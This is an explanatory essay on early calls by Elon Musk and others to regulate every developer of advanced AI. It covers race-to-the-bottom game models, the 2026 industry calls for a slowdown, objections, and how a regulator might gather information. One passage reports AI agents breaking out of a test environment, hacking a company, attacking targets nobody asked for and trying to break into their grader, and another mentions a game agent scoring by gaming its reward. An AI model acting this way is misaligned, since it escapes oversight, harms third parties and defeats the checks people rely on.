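# Early calls to regulate every developer of advanced AI, 2018–2020, and what they would have required

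## What was said between 2017 and 2020, and by whom

On 17 February 2020 Elon Musk, chief executive of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote on Twitter, "All orgs developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla." This is the best-known of several calls in those years for governments to oversee every developer of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), in any industry. No country had a law requiring this at the time.

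Musk was replying to Hao's *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI is a research laboratory that aims to build artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly the range of a human mind. Musk had helped to found it in 2015 as a non-profit, with backers who committed $1 billion, and had since left. In 2019 it became a "capped-profit" company, which takes investors' money but limits what they can earn. Hao argued that competition and the pursuit of funding had eroded the founders' ideals of openness, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk* (2020). She had spent three days in OpenAI's office and found that its private conduct did not match its public statements, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020).

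Musk agreed with her. He wrote that OpenAI "should be more open" and that his confidence in its research director, Dario Amodei, "for safety is not high". Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism* recorded the remark about Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, a rival developer. Musk then wrote that all organisations developing advanced AI should be regulated. When someone asked whether the rules should come from individual governments or from a global organisation such as the United Nations, he answered "Both". Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns that all A.I. must be regulated, even at Tesla* (2020) reproduced the messages with their dates.

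Musk's ten words are little basis for a law, but they give some indication of whom he wanted regulated. "Orgs" covers non-profit laboratories as well as commercial firms, and OpenAI had been both within five years. "Developing" places the burden on whoever makes a system, before anyone sells or uses it. By naming Tesla, Musk included his own company, and one that does more than develop AI. He did not define "advanced", though the scope of the regulation depends on it.

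### Musk's earlier statements

By his own account, Musk had been urging AI regulation for years. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to encourage AI regulation, not to promote Tesla or SpaceX. Fortune added that the two had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015. Musk's account is the only source for what he told Obama, but there are transcripts of his remarks from July 2017 onward.

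On 15 July 2017, Elon Musk spoke to the National Governors Association. When Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs, Musk gave a wider warning. He said AI was a rare case in which government had to be "proactive in regulation, instead of reactive", because a reaction would come too late. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, also reported that he wanted regulators to slow down "all the teams in the game", since a company that slowed down alone would fall behind in the race. GeekWire reported that Musk wanted a federal agency straight away, and that its first task would be to "gain insight" into the threat.

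Earlier in the same session, Musk warned the governors that rules are "immortal" unless somebody repeals them, and he recalled old state laws that required a person with a lantern to walk a hundred paces ahead of every automobile. The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology* gives both passages. He made an exception for AI, and his own companies were already regulated. The Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency oversee his cars, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees his rockets. He found this "pretty irksome", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, but he doubted that anyone would abolish the FAA and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners in a bad quarter.

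Musk's warnings annoyed others in the industry. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, called his remarks on the risks "pretty irresponsible", and Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed the demand for prompt regulation as "nuts". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". On Tesla's earnings call in early August 2017, he made a more modest case. He said that any risk to the public deserves "at least insight from the government", as distinct from oversight, so that officials would understand what is going on before deciding which rules are appropriate. He denied that he wanted to stop the development of AI. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, printed the remarks in full and noted that there was "no word" on how he would get government to act. About a week later, he returned to the broader position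 that AI should face the same regulation as anything else that endangers the public, in tweets that Segarra (2017) reported in *Elon Musk*.

In March 2018, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, Musk called for a public body with "insight and then oversight to confirm that everyone is developing AI safely" (quoted in Preliasco, 2018, *Our Last Innovation?*). This is the clearest early statement that the rules should reach every developer. At the same event, he described AI as "far more dangerous than nukes".

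Musk discussed regulation in two interviews that autumn. The journalist Kara Swisher of the technology site Recode interviewed him for 80 minutes on 31 October 2018, according to GeekWire, and Recode published the conversation two days later. Musk recommended a government committee that would spend "a year or two" studying AI and then draw up rules in consultation with industry. When Swisher asked whether he saw that happening, he said, "I do not." *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* (Piper, 2018) reprinted the exchange on the news site Vox (copy on NowComment). Later that November, he told the television programme "Axios on HBO" that he expected little from Washington because regulation arrives in a way that is "slow and linear", while the threat is exponential. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he also described dangers that needed no new technology, including cheap drones that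 use face recognition to find and kill a chosen person.

The last statement before the 2020 exchange came in Musk's interview with the podcast host Lex Fridman, which Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #49 (2019)* dates to 12 November 2019. Musk asked for "a government agency that oversees anything related to AI" and checks that AI poses no risk to public safety. He compared it with the regulators of food and drugs, cars and aircraft. He also made his fullest complaint about delay, according to the transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* episode. He said that car makers fought a seatbelt requirement "tooth and nail" for a decade or more, even though the value of seatbelts was plain.

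Musk's proposals varied across these statements. He called for an agency in July 2017, a "public body" in March 2018, a committee that autumn and an agency again in 2019; by February 2020 the proposed institution had national and international branches. The scope also varied, since "anything related to AI" would cover a spam filter and "advanced AI" presumably would not. Until late 2018, he fairly consistently wanted government to learn about AI before writing rules. Throughout, he wanted a public body to oversee AI, but he has since changed his mind. In July 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk wanted competing laboratories to review the most advanced models before release, with government stepping in only as a last resort.

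### Developers, narrow systems and the timing of rules

A developer designs and trains an AI system, and a deployer puts it to use. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays is a deployer, and the firm that trained the software is its developer. One company can be both, as Tesla is when it trains its driver-assistance software, Autopilot, and fits it to its own cars. Musk's sentence applies only to developers, so a firm that only buys AI would fall outside it, however risky the use.

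Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks, such as steering a car or playing a board game. General AI would handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence usually means a general system that far exceeds people at them. Musk feared superintelligence most. He said at South by Southwest that narrow systems would bring lost jobs and better weapons, but that this was not a "species-level risk", whereas "digital super-intelligence is", according to Eurasia Review's *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*.

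The words "including Tesla" are hard to reconcile with what Musk wrote in 2018. In February of that year, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker said on a podcast that if Musk took the threat seriously he would stop building self-driving cars, "the first kind of advanced AI that we're going to see". Musk replied scornfully that Pinker did not understand the difference between "functional/narrow AI (eg. car)" and general AI, which would have a million times more computing power and an open-ended goal. Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*, sided with Musk and classed Autopilot as a narrow system, but said that work on it might contribute something to general AI.

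Two years later Musk listed Tesla among the organisations developing "advanced AI". Perhaps he had come to think that driving software, though narrow, was advanced enough to need a regulator. Perhaps he meant that a company with Tesla's engineers and computers might go on to build something more general. Or he may have wanted to show that he was not asking for an exemption. His message is consistent with all three readings, but legislators would have had to choose, because the first would cover every maker of driver-assistance software and the second hardly any.

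Most safety law has come after harm. People die, the public protests, and years later a legislature creates an agency or a court awards damages. A preventive rule makes the developer meet some standard while the product is still in development. Musk argued for preventive rules on the grounds that society had survived its mistakes with cars, aircraft, drugs and food, but might not survive a mistake with AI. The physicist Max Tegmark made the same point in an interview that Piper quoted. He said people invented the fire extinguisher after misusing fire and the seatbelt after crashing cars, but with nuclear weapons and AI "we don't want to learn from our mistakes".

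Musk's own anecdote about the lantern shows how early rules can fail. Legislators wrote that rule early, for a machine they feared and did not yet understand, and it was useless. Early rules for AI could also be useless. Musk's preference for studying AI before making any rules at least partly addresses this problem, although study takes time, and his main complaint was the lack of time.

In early 2020, such a regulator would have found little to inspect that resembled a superintelligence. OpenAI had released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, after holding it back for months for fear of misuse. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from a large body of text. It could write passages on almost any subject, but they soon became incoherent. Its successor GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, did not appear until mid-2020. AlphaGo Zero, from Google's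 laboratory DeepMind, had taught itself to play the board game Go at a superhuman level in about 70 hours, as Preliasco recounted. Autopilot and similar products could keep a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but a human driver had to supervise them. Piper had noted in 2018 that self-driving cars still struggled to tell a drifting plastic bag from an obstacle or to predict what a cyclist would do next.

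Even specialists disagreed widely about how fast AI would advance. Hao reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when general AI would arrive, and that half of them expected it within 15 years. People who shared that expectation had reason to want a regulator in place early, but to others Musk's call looked like a demand for rules about machines that nobody knew how to build.

### Other calls for regulation

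Musk was not the only executive asking for rules in these years, but the others mostly wanted to bind different people.

- **Google.** Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the Financial Times in January 2020 that "we need to be clear-eyed about what could go wrong" with AI, a line that Digital Trends set beside Musk's messages. His rules would have fallen on those who build or use AI in particular sectors, such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles.
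- **IBM.** In the same month the company proposed duties for both the providers and the owners of AI systems, which would grow with the risk of the use.
- **Microsoft.** Its president, Brad Smith, had asked in 2018 for a law on facial recognition, which would have bound the companies that sell that one technology and the businesses and police forces that use it.

Digital rights groups and the American Civil Liberties Union went further on facial recognition, demanding more transparency or a complete ban. Even a complete ban could leave most developers unaffected, because it would apply only to laboratories working on facial recognition. Musk's wording would cover a laboratory as soon as it started developing advanced AI, even if it had no product or customers.

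Some people who shared Musk's worry about general AI put less weight on law. Allison Duettmann, a researcher at the Foresight Institute in California, ran a workshop at the same festival in 2018. She thought it impossible to stop states and companies from developing AI, and spoke of "social coordination" among developers to keep the work safe. Like Musk's call, this would cover every developer, but no outside body would oversee them.

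Musk offered no bill with his call, and no list of duties or penalties. The content of such a law has to be inferred from his remarks on other occasions and from the fuller drafts that legal scholars and policy researchers were writing at about the same time. Those scholars and researchers had to settle questions he left open, starting with why the law should cover every developer.

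## Why the calls covered every developer

Musk told the governors in July 2017 that competition pushes AI developers to skip precautions, which is why he wanted the rules to cover every developer. He wanted them in place before any disaster because, he said, governments usually regulate a technology only years after it has hurt people.

### The race argument

Musk argued that competition would push even a company with no particular wish to build AI into building it. If a competitor built AI and the company did not, he said, "they will crush you". The company then could not take its time over safety, because its shareholders would ask why the competitor was going faster. He concluded, according to e-Discovery Team's transcript, that regulators should make all the companies pause until the regulators were convinced it was safe to go on. If a regulator slowed only some of them, the others would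 pull ahead.

In a hypothetical example, two firms are each about to release an AI system, and each can either test it thoroughly or rush it out. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, with firm A's payoff first.

| | Firm B tests | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to test, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If A expects B to rush, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by rushing. A does better by rushing in both cases, and B is in the same position, so both rush and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

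Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 for rushing. Rushing is then worth 2 against a firm that tests and 0 against a firm that rushes, while testing is still worth 3 and 1 respectively, so both firms test and get 3 each. Nobody pays the penalty, and both firms are better off than without the law. A company could therefore sincerely ask the government to regulate it, as long as the same rule covers its rival.

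If the law exempts firm B, firm A still tests, because 1 is better than 0. B rushes, because it faces no penalty and 4 is better than 3. A ends up with 1, which is less than it would have had with no law at all, and B ends up with 4. The public still gets one rushed system.

The example assumes that the regulator always catches a firm that rushes. If it catches rushing only half the time, a penalty of 2 averages out to 1, which exactly cancels the gain from rushing, and the law no longer gives anyone a reason to test. The payoffs also assume that rushing is not very dangerous to the firm itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a two-firm race in which a firm that always cuts corners may lose everything it has won. With that paper's numbers, and if each firm chooses one policy and keeps to it, both firms rush when the chance of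 that loss is below about 52%, and both play safe without any law when it is above about 92%. Between those values, each firm does best by making the same choice as the other. A law is therefore most needed where rushing endangers other people more than it endangers the firm.

The most important assumption is that the exempt firm is in the same race, since B's haste hurts A only if B might finish first. A car maker training driving software was probably not competing with OpenAI to build general AI in 2020. If it was not, exempting it would not have put OpenAI at a disadvantage, and the race argument gives no reason to include it. Tesla did compete with the laboratories for staff, but that is a much weaker link than racing to build the same product. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, reports that Musk told Facebook's researchers at a dinner in November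 2014 that AI was dangerous, and a few weeks later phoned one of them, LeCun, to ask for the names of people who could work on Tesla's self-driving project.

### Formal models of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the argument a mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. In the model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build the system without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. A team can improve its chance of winning by lowering its safety level, and when it does, the others have a reason to lower theirs. The front-runner takes more risks when it has a close competitor.

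Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this reasoning to AI companies. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They used a table like the one above, with letters in place of numbers, and added the probability *p* that the other firm cooperates, meaning that it keeps up an acceptable investment in safety. A firm should cooperate when

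*p* × (payoff if both cooperate) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if it cooperates alone)

is greater than

*p* × (payoff if it alone defects) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if both defect).

With the invented numbers, the first sum is 1 + 2*p* and the second is 2 + 2*p*. The second is larger by 1 whatever *p* is, so in that example trust between the firms cannot solve the problem and somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty does this by making defection less attractive.

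Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. AI companies in 2019 had few such constraints. This supports Musk, but Askell and colleagues were more cautious than he was. They conceded that being first may not be worth much in AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research. They also pointed out that companies deal with one another repeatedly and can reward or punish one another, which makes cooperation easier than if they met only once. They mostly recommended steps for the industry, such as doing joint research on safety and opening more of its work to oversight. Nuclear power offered a precedent for self-regulation, because an industry institute inspects the plants. But that institute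 may work well because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can impose sanctions.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when firms would slow down without any law requiring it. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and two firms choose how fast to develop. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when that risk is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high, while at intermediate levels either can happen. But the firms consider only their own losses, so they could keep racing even when the risk is far too large for the public. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts.

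Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, used a model to compare one firm's restraint with a rule for all. "Frontier" means the most capable general AI systems of their time. In the model, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. When they race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not offer them as estimates. The comparison matters more than the figures, and it favours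 a rule that binds every laboratory in the race.

Gan found that the race would also end if every laboratory published its findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. This bears on Musk's complaint that OpenAI "should be more open". In practice, laboratories publish later and less completely, and publication also helps foreign rivals.

All of these models describe firms competing for the same prize. They justify regulating every firm racing to build general AI, a smaller group than "all orgs developing advanced AI".

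### The timing argument

Musk's second argument, that regulating AI years after it causes harm would be too late, depends on whether the first serious accident can be undone. If it cannot, there would be no chance to improve the rules afterward, so they have to be in place before the accident.

Askell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about lawsuits. The prospect of paying damages makes a company careful only if the company and the courts would survive the disaster, and only up to the amount the company can pay. It therefore has little financial reason to work harder to prevent a disaster a hundred times worse than one that would bankrupt it. They also thought that if AI advanced in a sudden leap, checks made in advance could work better than liability or the market.

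This argument also affects who should be covered. If one developer's mistake could be irreversible, other developers' caution cannot make up for it. If the mistake could happen in the laboratory, before there is a product, rules on how customers use AI would come too late. But the argument applies only to developers that could cause such a disaster, and in 2020 nobody could say with confidence which those were. It also does not settle when regulation should begin, since "before the disaster" could have meant 2017 or 2027.

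Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, made the timing argument more recently in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that four years earlier AI could hardly write a sensible line of code, and that it now does most of the programming at the big AI developers. If a legislature spent several years on a bill, AI would have changed greatly by the time it finished.

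### The slowdown calls of 2026

In 2020 Musk said that his confidence in Amodei on safety was "not high". On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Musk agreed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom", and proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it (Wheatley 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

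The second step had a legal obstacle that Musk never mentioned in 2017. Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government for a waiver. President Trump was not receptive, telling reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 29 September, five AI developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model it does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster.

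The companies tried again on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits. One limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported these details on 2 December, along with Amodei's reason for wanting legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

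The reasoning behind the recent calls for a slowdown is largely Musk's from 2017. A company that slows down alone falls behind, so the rule has to bind its rivals too. But the people now making the argument run the companies in the race, whereas Musk had left OpenAI by 2020. They also ask for specific limits on development, while he wanted government to study the subject first. And they want to bind frontier companies, a narrower group than Musk's "all orgs" that would probably exclude a firm making only driving software. Musk's own position is less clear. He backed the slowdown in September, two months after proposing that rival laboratories review one another's models.

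None of this has produced a federal law. Legislation in Congress has largely stalled, although *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expected that to change when the Democrats take control of both houses in January.

### Objections to early regulation

Musk's critics in 2017 and 2018 mostly thought he was worrying about something imaginary. Zuckerberg said panic at such an early stage could deprive people of the benefits of self-driving cars and AI in health care. When the writer Sam Harris warned of an arms race towards superintelligence, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told him, "This is something you have made up." Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that among AI scientists the case for worrying now was "very much a fringe argument". In remarks that Morris reported, Pinker observed that Musk was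 not worried about his own cars deciding to "make a beeline across sidewalks and parks".

Hassabis considered Musk's views extreme, but he offered a reply in 2018, when he told Metz that the threat had not arrived and that people should "use the downtime, when things are calm, to prepare". The critics' confidence about what AI could not do was also questionable. Two weeks before DeepMind revealed a machine that could beat professional Go players, LeCun had said such a machine was unlikely. Still, there was little direct evidence of danger at the time. One of Metz's examples was an OpenAI system that learned to score points in a boat-racing video game by spinning in circles and ramming other boats.

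The evidence is much stronger now, and it is no longer reasonable to call loss of control a made-up problem. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. He acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, a forecast people can reasonably doubt.

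Other critics accept that AI could be dangerous but object that early rules would damage a young technology. Askell and colleagues warned that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase risk, and that regulators would need a detailed understanding of AI that they might lack. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) turned this objection into a model. In the model, firms race towards a large prize that is fairly close, and a firm that ignores safety moves faster but may suffer a disaster. If ignoring safety makes a firm 50% faster, regulation helps only when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range firms are careful anyway, and below it the gain from speed outweighs the risk, so a safety rule makes the firms worse off on average.

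This is a useful warning against regulating automatically, but the model measures welfare by the payoffs of the firms in the race. Few people outside those firms would accept a 30% chance of disaster because the developers gained overall. If the model counted harm to bystanders, there would be a case for regulation at a much lower level of risk.

Amodei has conceded part of the objection. He wrote in September that slowing down had made "little sense" in 2023, because the systems of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. That would apply even more strongly to GPT-2. This is a good argument against a pause in 2020, but a weaker one against what Musk usually asked for, since a government body that spent a year or two studying AI would not have delayed anyone's work.

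The charge that regulation protects big companies was less prominent in Musk's early disputes but has become central. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. He wrote that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, by contrast, wants regulation and agrees there is a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the company currently winning the race decide how the race should slow down.

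Sacks is right about fixed costs, and his point is strongest against a law that covers every developer. An audit that a company with billions in revenue would easily afford could put a ten-person firm out of business. The obvious remedy is to exempt small developers, which is consistent with the race argument if they are not in the race. But VandeHei and Allen cite safety advocates, who point out that anyone can download some of the smaller models and alter them, leaving few guardrails. An exemption by size would therefore spare the firms Sacks worries about but leave some of the danger in place. Answering Karpf's objection would require legislators, rather than Anthropic, to write the limits.

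The hardest objection to answer is that a national law does not bind foreign rivals. Askell and colleagues noted that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so countries might compete to offer the lightest rules. Rindels reported in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future* that when this came up in 2017, Musk said companies might "squawk" and threaten to leave, but that Boeing had stayed in the United States despite strict regulation of aircraft. That is a fair answer about American companies moving abroad, but it does not address a Chinese developer that was never in the United States. In the two-firm example, that developer is the exempt firm, which rushes and gets 4 while the regulated firm gets 1. The race argument for covering every developer is therefore also an argument against a rule that applies in only one country.

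In 2020 Musk called for both national and international regulation, but he did not explain how to get rival powers to agree. Amodei rejects a complete halt because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its restrictions on chip exports, which help preserve its lead, and to use some of that lead to slow down while it negotiates with China. By the end of November the two governments had taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but they had not agreed to limit the speed of development.

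## The proposed regulator and how it would have learned what developers were doing

A regulator that covered every developer would have to know who the developers were and what they were building. Musk wanted the government to find this out before it wrote any rules.

### Insight before rules

Musk told Swisher in a 2018 interview, according to the copy on NowComment, about a committee that would study AI, and perhaps other dangerous technologies, for a year or two and then draft rules with industry. An agency would then enforce the rules, a stage he called oversight.

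According to the Singju Post transcript, he had said on Joe Rogan's podcast two months earlier that the response to a dangerous technology is usually slow and ends with the same steps, first an "insights committee", then rulemaking, then oversight. His plan would take these steps in the same order but begin them before anyone had died.

The plan might still have been too slow. A committee that took the full two years from November 2018 would have started before OpenAI announced GPT-2 and finished after the far larger GPT-3 appeared. Much of what it learned about language models in its first year would have been out of date when it reported, and the rules would still not have been written. The government needed a steady supply of information more than a single study. In July 2017, GeekWire reported, Musk had proposed setting up the agency first, with gaining insight as its initial task. That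 looks like the better arrangement.

When Musk spoke to Swisher, Congress had already created the nearest thing to his committee. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was set up in August 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and delivered its final report in March 2021. But it studied how the United States could stay ahead of its rivals and use AI for defence, and it could only advise. Its 15 members included senior people from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google, who brought expertise but were unlikely to investigate their own employers.

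### What the first step needed in law

Musk presented insight into AI development as the modest part of his request, but a committee that could only invite companies to talk would have learned only what they chose to tell it. To learn more, it would have needed a list of developers, the power to demand information, a way to protect trade secrets, and staff who could understand the answers.

The United States still has no register of AI developers or models, as Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out, although it registers cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings. China registers algorithms and chatbots. Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, proposed an American register in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers of the most advanced models would tell the government:

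- how much computing power and data they used in training, and where the data came from
- how many parameters the model has (the numbers that training adjusts)
- which tests they ran, and what they know about the model's abilities and risks.

The model would not have to pass any test, but its developer would face penalties for lying or leaving things out. A business that bought an unregistered model would also face penalties, much as an employer is liable for failing to check that a new recruit is allowed to work in the country. Customers would therefore do much of the enforcement, and foreign developers would have to register to sell their models.

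This scheme would not have met Musk's 2020 request, because it applies only to developers that want to deploy a model, and he wanted to cover anyone developing one. OpenAI had almost no customers in February 2020, so there were few buyers to check its registration. The government would have had to find such laboratories another way, perhaps through their purchases of computing power. It would also have had to define "advanced AI" before it could say who had to register, although the definition was one of the things the committee was supposed to study. The obvious solution was to make the first list broad and ask each developer for very little.

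The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, already had the power to order companies to file special reports on their business, even when it did not suspect them of wrongdoing. Congress could have given an AI committee a similar power.

Trade secrets are a harder problem in AI than in most industries. A car regulator can buy a car and crash it, and an outside engineer can take a medical device apart. Hadfield notes that academics cannot afford to rebuild the largest AI models, and that developers rely on secrecy more than on patents, which would require them to publish their methods. She proposes that developers disclose to the government alone, as taxpayers do. American law already makes it a crime for federal officials to leak trade secrets, so in 2020 the law mainly lacked a duty to disclose.

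Sam Altman had suggested a way to avoid the problem in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the first week of March 2015, some months before he and Musk helped to found OpenAI. Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, called on all governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He wanted a new agency because he thought the US government had "broken all trust with the tech community". The agency would search worldwide for groups that seemed to be training such a system or already getting help from one. Companies would periodically show it what their systems could do, but would not have to explain how they worked. Altman thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading drafts.

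Companies would find Altman's version easier to accept than Hadfield's, but the agency would learn less from it. Officials watching a demonstration would see what a system did that day, on tasks the company may have chosen, but not which safety tests it had failed or what the company planned to train next. Altman partly made up for this by suggesting that outsiders review some of the code once development had passed a certain point.

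Staffing may have been the greatest difficulty. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) observed that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. They added that most people designing regulation had trained in the humanities and social sciences. A committee with that background could have misunderstood even thorough disclosures.

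### Musk's three model agencies

Musk called for a "government referee", according to Global Government Forum's *Elon Musk urges governments to protect public from AI* (2019). In the Fridman interview of November 2019, he named the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the FAA as precedents, but the three agencies work in quite different ways.

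| | FDA, for new drugs | FAA, for aircraft | NHTSA, for cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Can block human trials, and must approve the drug | Must certify the design | Gives no approval |
| Who checks | The company runs the trials and FDA staff review the results | Largely the maker's own staff, on the FAA's behalf | The maker, which certifies its own cars |
| If a fault appears later | Can withdraw approval | Can ground the aircraft | Can order a recall |

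Under the FDA's system, OpenAI would have needed permission to release GPT-2. Under NHTSA's, it would have declared that GPT-2 met whatever standards existed and released it, and the agency would have acted if something went wrong. But OpenAI published GPT-2 for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Musk's own argument that the first serious accident with AI could be irreversible also counts against NHTSA's system, because a recall would then come too late.

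The FDA also learns more than NHTSA about the products it regulates. A drug company must give the FDA its trial data before it can sell a drug, while NHTSA learns about many defects only from complaints and crashes. A government that wanted to know what AI developers were doing would have good reason to copy the FDA.

However, the FDA can rely on broad agreement between drug companies and officials about how to run a clinical trial and what counts as a good result. Hadfield describes even today's methods of probing AI models for dangerous behaviour as largely ad hoc. In 2020 an AI agency with the FDA's powers would have had to approve or reject systems without an accepted test of safety. This supports Musk's view that insight should come before rules. It also helps to explain the appeal of softer designs, such as the legal scholar Matthew Scherer's 2016 proposal for an agency whose certification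 would be optional.

### Delegated checking and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA's approach of relying on manufacturers' own engineers is tempting for a regulator that has few. The agency used to appoint individual engineers at each company. The company paid them, but they reported directly to the FAA. Under a later programme, Organization Designation Authorization, it authorises a unit inside the company instead. The company chooses and manages the unit's staff, and the FAA makes spot checks.

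Boeing had such a unit when it developed the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push its nose down without any command from the pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Clark and Hadfield attributed the failure to the FAA's lack of oversight while Boeing was developing MCAS.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general had been reporting weaknesses in the system for years. In 2011 the inspector general found that manufacturers had appointed or kept engineers with poor records, sometimes over the objections of FAA staff. The FAA's audits for 2005 to 2008 contained 45 cases in which the agency had missed failures in safety certification, including one in which there was no evidence that anyone had run critical tests on an engine part. A 2012 investigation supported complaints by FAA employees that their managers had overruled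 attempts to hold Boeing to account. By 2015 one inspector oversaw almost 400 people doing the FAA's work at manufacturers and had reviewed the work of nine in a year.

After the crashes, a U.S. House committee found that Boeing had withheld a flight simulator test result from the FAA. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

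Delegation can still coexist with a good safety record. No passenger on a large American airline died in an accident between February 2009 and April 2018, while manufacturers were doing much of the FAA's checking. But aviation had detailed standards and decades of accident investigations to draw on. An OpenAI employee checking GPT-2 for the government in 2020 would have had no comparable standard to apply, and the same reasons as Boeing's staff to keep their employer happy.

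### Private regulators under licence

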